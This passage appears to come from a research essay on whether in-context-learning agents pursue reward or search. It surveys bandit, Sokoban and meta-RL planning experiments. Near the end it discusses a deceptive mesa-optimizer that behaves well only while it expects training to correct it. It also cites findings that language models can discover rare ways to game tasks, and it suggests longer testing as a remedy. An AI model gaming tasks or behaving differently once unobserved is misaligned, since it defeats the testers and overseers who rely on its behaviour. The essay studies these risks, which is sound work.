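Separating the two would require a reward input that is high but carries no information about the task. For example, researchers could train an agent on machines with three arms, one of which never pays, and then show it a false reward of 1 whenever it pulls that arm. A Bayesian observer that had learned from training that the arm is worthless would ignore the false reward, while an agent that pursues the reward input would keep pulling the arm. An agent that ignored the false reward would clearly not be pursuing the input. If it kept pulling the arm, the result would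 be ambiguous, because it might just be repeating whatever action was last followed by a 1.

Other experiments remove the reward input and measure how much worse the agent adapts:

- *Vintix* (2025) trained a transformer for simulated robot tasks with and without rewards. Without them, it ended at a lower level of performance and, on one of the two collections of tasks, improved more slowly.
- *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed only the previous reward from its model's observations. On a task where a simulated robot rarely receives any reward, this made little difference with prerecorded experience but substantially worsened adaptation when the agent had to collect its own.
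- *From Memories to Maps* (2025) set every reward in a transformer's context to zero and looked at how the network represented its surroundings. With real rewards, the rewarded location sometimes lay further from the others.

All of this shows that such agents use reward as information, which an agent must do to succeed at bandit tasks, but it does not show that they pursue reward.

It is unclear whether language models even use reward when they learn in context. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six models records of earlier attempts and the reward for each. The models improved as the records accumulated, but they improved almost as much when the researchers flipped, randomised or removed the rewards, even when the models were told to reason about the rewards. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learn from the attempts as examples.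 A rising score over a history therefore doesn't show that an agent is learning from reward, let alone seeking it.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to testing for pursuit. A language model chooses a number, with a hint in a field labelled "reward" that an odd number will score. A checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an early one did. During training, the model also increasingly followed the hint when the label was "score" or "grade", but it didn't follow it when the label was "cost" or "loss". So it was not just following any conspicuous hint. It may have been seeking a high score, or it may have taken the field to state what the task required.

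### Planning in an agent that plays Sokoban

Better evidence of something like search comes from recurrent agents trained on Sokoban, where a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban has no hidden task to infer, so the agent can use its memory to plan instead.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation in one such network that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. They describe it as causal, meaning that it helps determine those moves. Over the first few steps of a level, the represented plan becomes longer and better. The network also tends to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it commits to a push. Taufeeque and colleagues show that training encourages this pacing.

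Experimenters can also provide the extra time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) cites earlier work in which the same kind of network's solve rate rose by 4.7% when it saw the first image of a puzzle ten times. Unlike a bandit agent, which improves by receiving new evidence, this agent improves by processing the same evidence for longer, as Hubinger and colleagues expected of networks that can store intermediate results.

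*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also locates the plan inside the network. Many parts of the hidden state, which the paper calls path channels, represent how inclined the agent is to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. To explain how the network builds its plan, the paper examines the learned filters that act on these channels.

This is much closer to search than anything in the bandit results, because the network holds a plan in memory and revises it before acting. The definition also requires an explicit objective, which is harder to establish. A network could extend promising paths and drop blocked ones without ever comparing the scores of complete plans. Whether that counts as searching for high-scoring plans or as a very good procedure for constructing a single plan depends partly on how broadly we read the definition.

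### Learning which simulations to run

The process is easier to observe in a network that loses some reward when it considers its options. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, trained a GRU by recurrent meta-reinforcement learning and gave it "mental actions" alongside ordinary ones. A mental action sends a query to a separate module, which returns a piece of information. This slightly reduces the network's reward but doesn't change the environment. The network has to learn which queries to send and when to stop.

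In the simplest task, the agent chooses between two or three snacks of unknown value, and each query returns a noisy sample of one snack's value. The task closely resembles a bandit problem in which every pull carries a small penalty and only the final choice earns a reward. The agent learned to sample the snacks it was less certain about and, with three snacks, to stop attending to the worst one.

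In the more revealing planning task, the agent moves through a branching set of locations, each with its own reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible along one path. Before it moves, it can query locations, and the module returns each location's reward and its connections to neighbouring locations. The agent learned to query further along paths that had already yielded high totals. This resembles best-first search, a standard method that always extends the most promising path found so far. Unlike that method, the agent often queried locations near the start more than once, perhaps because its memory was imperfect.

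Chen and colleagues also tracked how each answer changed the agent's preferences. Suppose a location leads to two others, and the agent has already found a reward of 2 at one of them. Finding 5 at the other should make the first location more attractive, but finding 1 should change little, because the agent can still take the branch worth 2. The network learned roughly this rule, but when both branches were bad, its preference for the location leading to them did not fall as it should have.

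This agent considers places it has not visited, judges them by reward and then acts, so it meets more of the definition than the Sokoban network has been shown to meet. But its designers supplied the module that answers queries, so the network did not have to learn to simulate. They also divided each trial into a planning phase and an acting phase, and let the agent query a location only after querying the one leading to it. The network itself learned how to direct the search and combine its results.

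In another task, the agent had to simulate a walk around a loop of objects to decide whether to accept an offer. It queried the next object in the loop 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not tell the agent the rules for reward and stopping, because it could otherwise have memorised which decision suited which rules. This matters because training favours search only when a memorised answer would do worse.

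### Testing an agent whose behaviour depends on its history

An agent that adapts in its hidden state can behave differently late in a lifetime than at the start, whether it adapts by searching or by updating counts. A short test covers only the early part. In the eleven-arm bandit, a test that stopped after one pull would show only that the agent chose a poor arm, and the tester might reasonably conclude that the agent was incompetent.

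More short tests would not solve this, because a behaviour that appears only after 500 steps cannot show up in a 100-step test. More tests do help with rare behaviours. One that appears in one lifetime in a thousand has a 37% chance of escaping a thousand test lifetimes, and testing more of them will probably reveal it. Hubinger and colleagues list longer running times and more memories among the differences between training and use that are hard to eliminate. They worry in particular about an advanced mesa-optimizer that behaves well only while it expects training to correct it, and that could use such differences to tell when training has ended. Short tests can miss behaviour even in a network with no such strategy, because a long history can lead it into states that nobody has examined.

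How much testing is enough depends partly on what the hidden state contains. If a bandit agent's state depended only on its counts of successes and failures, a tester could check every combination of counts possible in a short lifetime. But trained networks often seem to keep several states where a Bayesian agent needs one, so two histories with the same counts may lead to different behaviour later.

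The same problem arises in language models, where more is at stake. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that models that reflect on feedback in context can discover rare ways to game a task, scoring well in ways its designers did not intend. The same models might not do this in a single attempt without feedback.

The direct remedy is to test the agent for as long as it will run in use, with histories that include failures, misleading rewards and changes of task. For a recurrent agent, testers can also save hidden states from late in long runs and start new tests from them, which avoids replaying the whole history. Another option is to reset the hidden state at regular intervals, so that the agent never runs longer between resets than it did in its tests. Each reset erases what the agent has learned since the last one, and resetting limits the agent's history only if nothing else, such as a file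 of notes, carries it forward.
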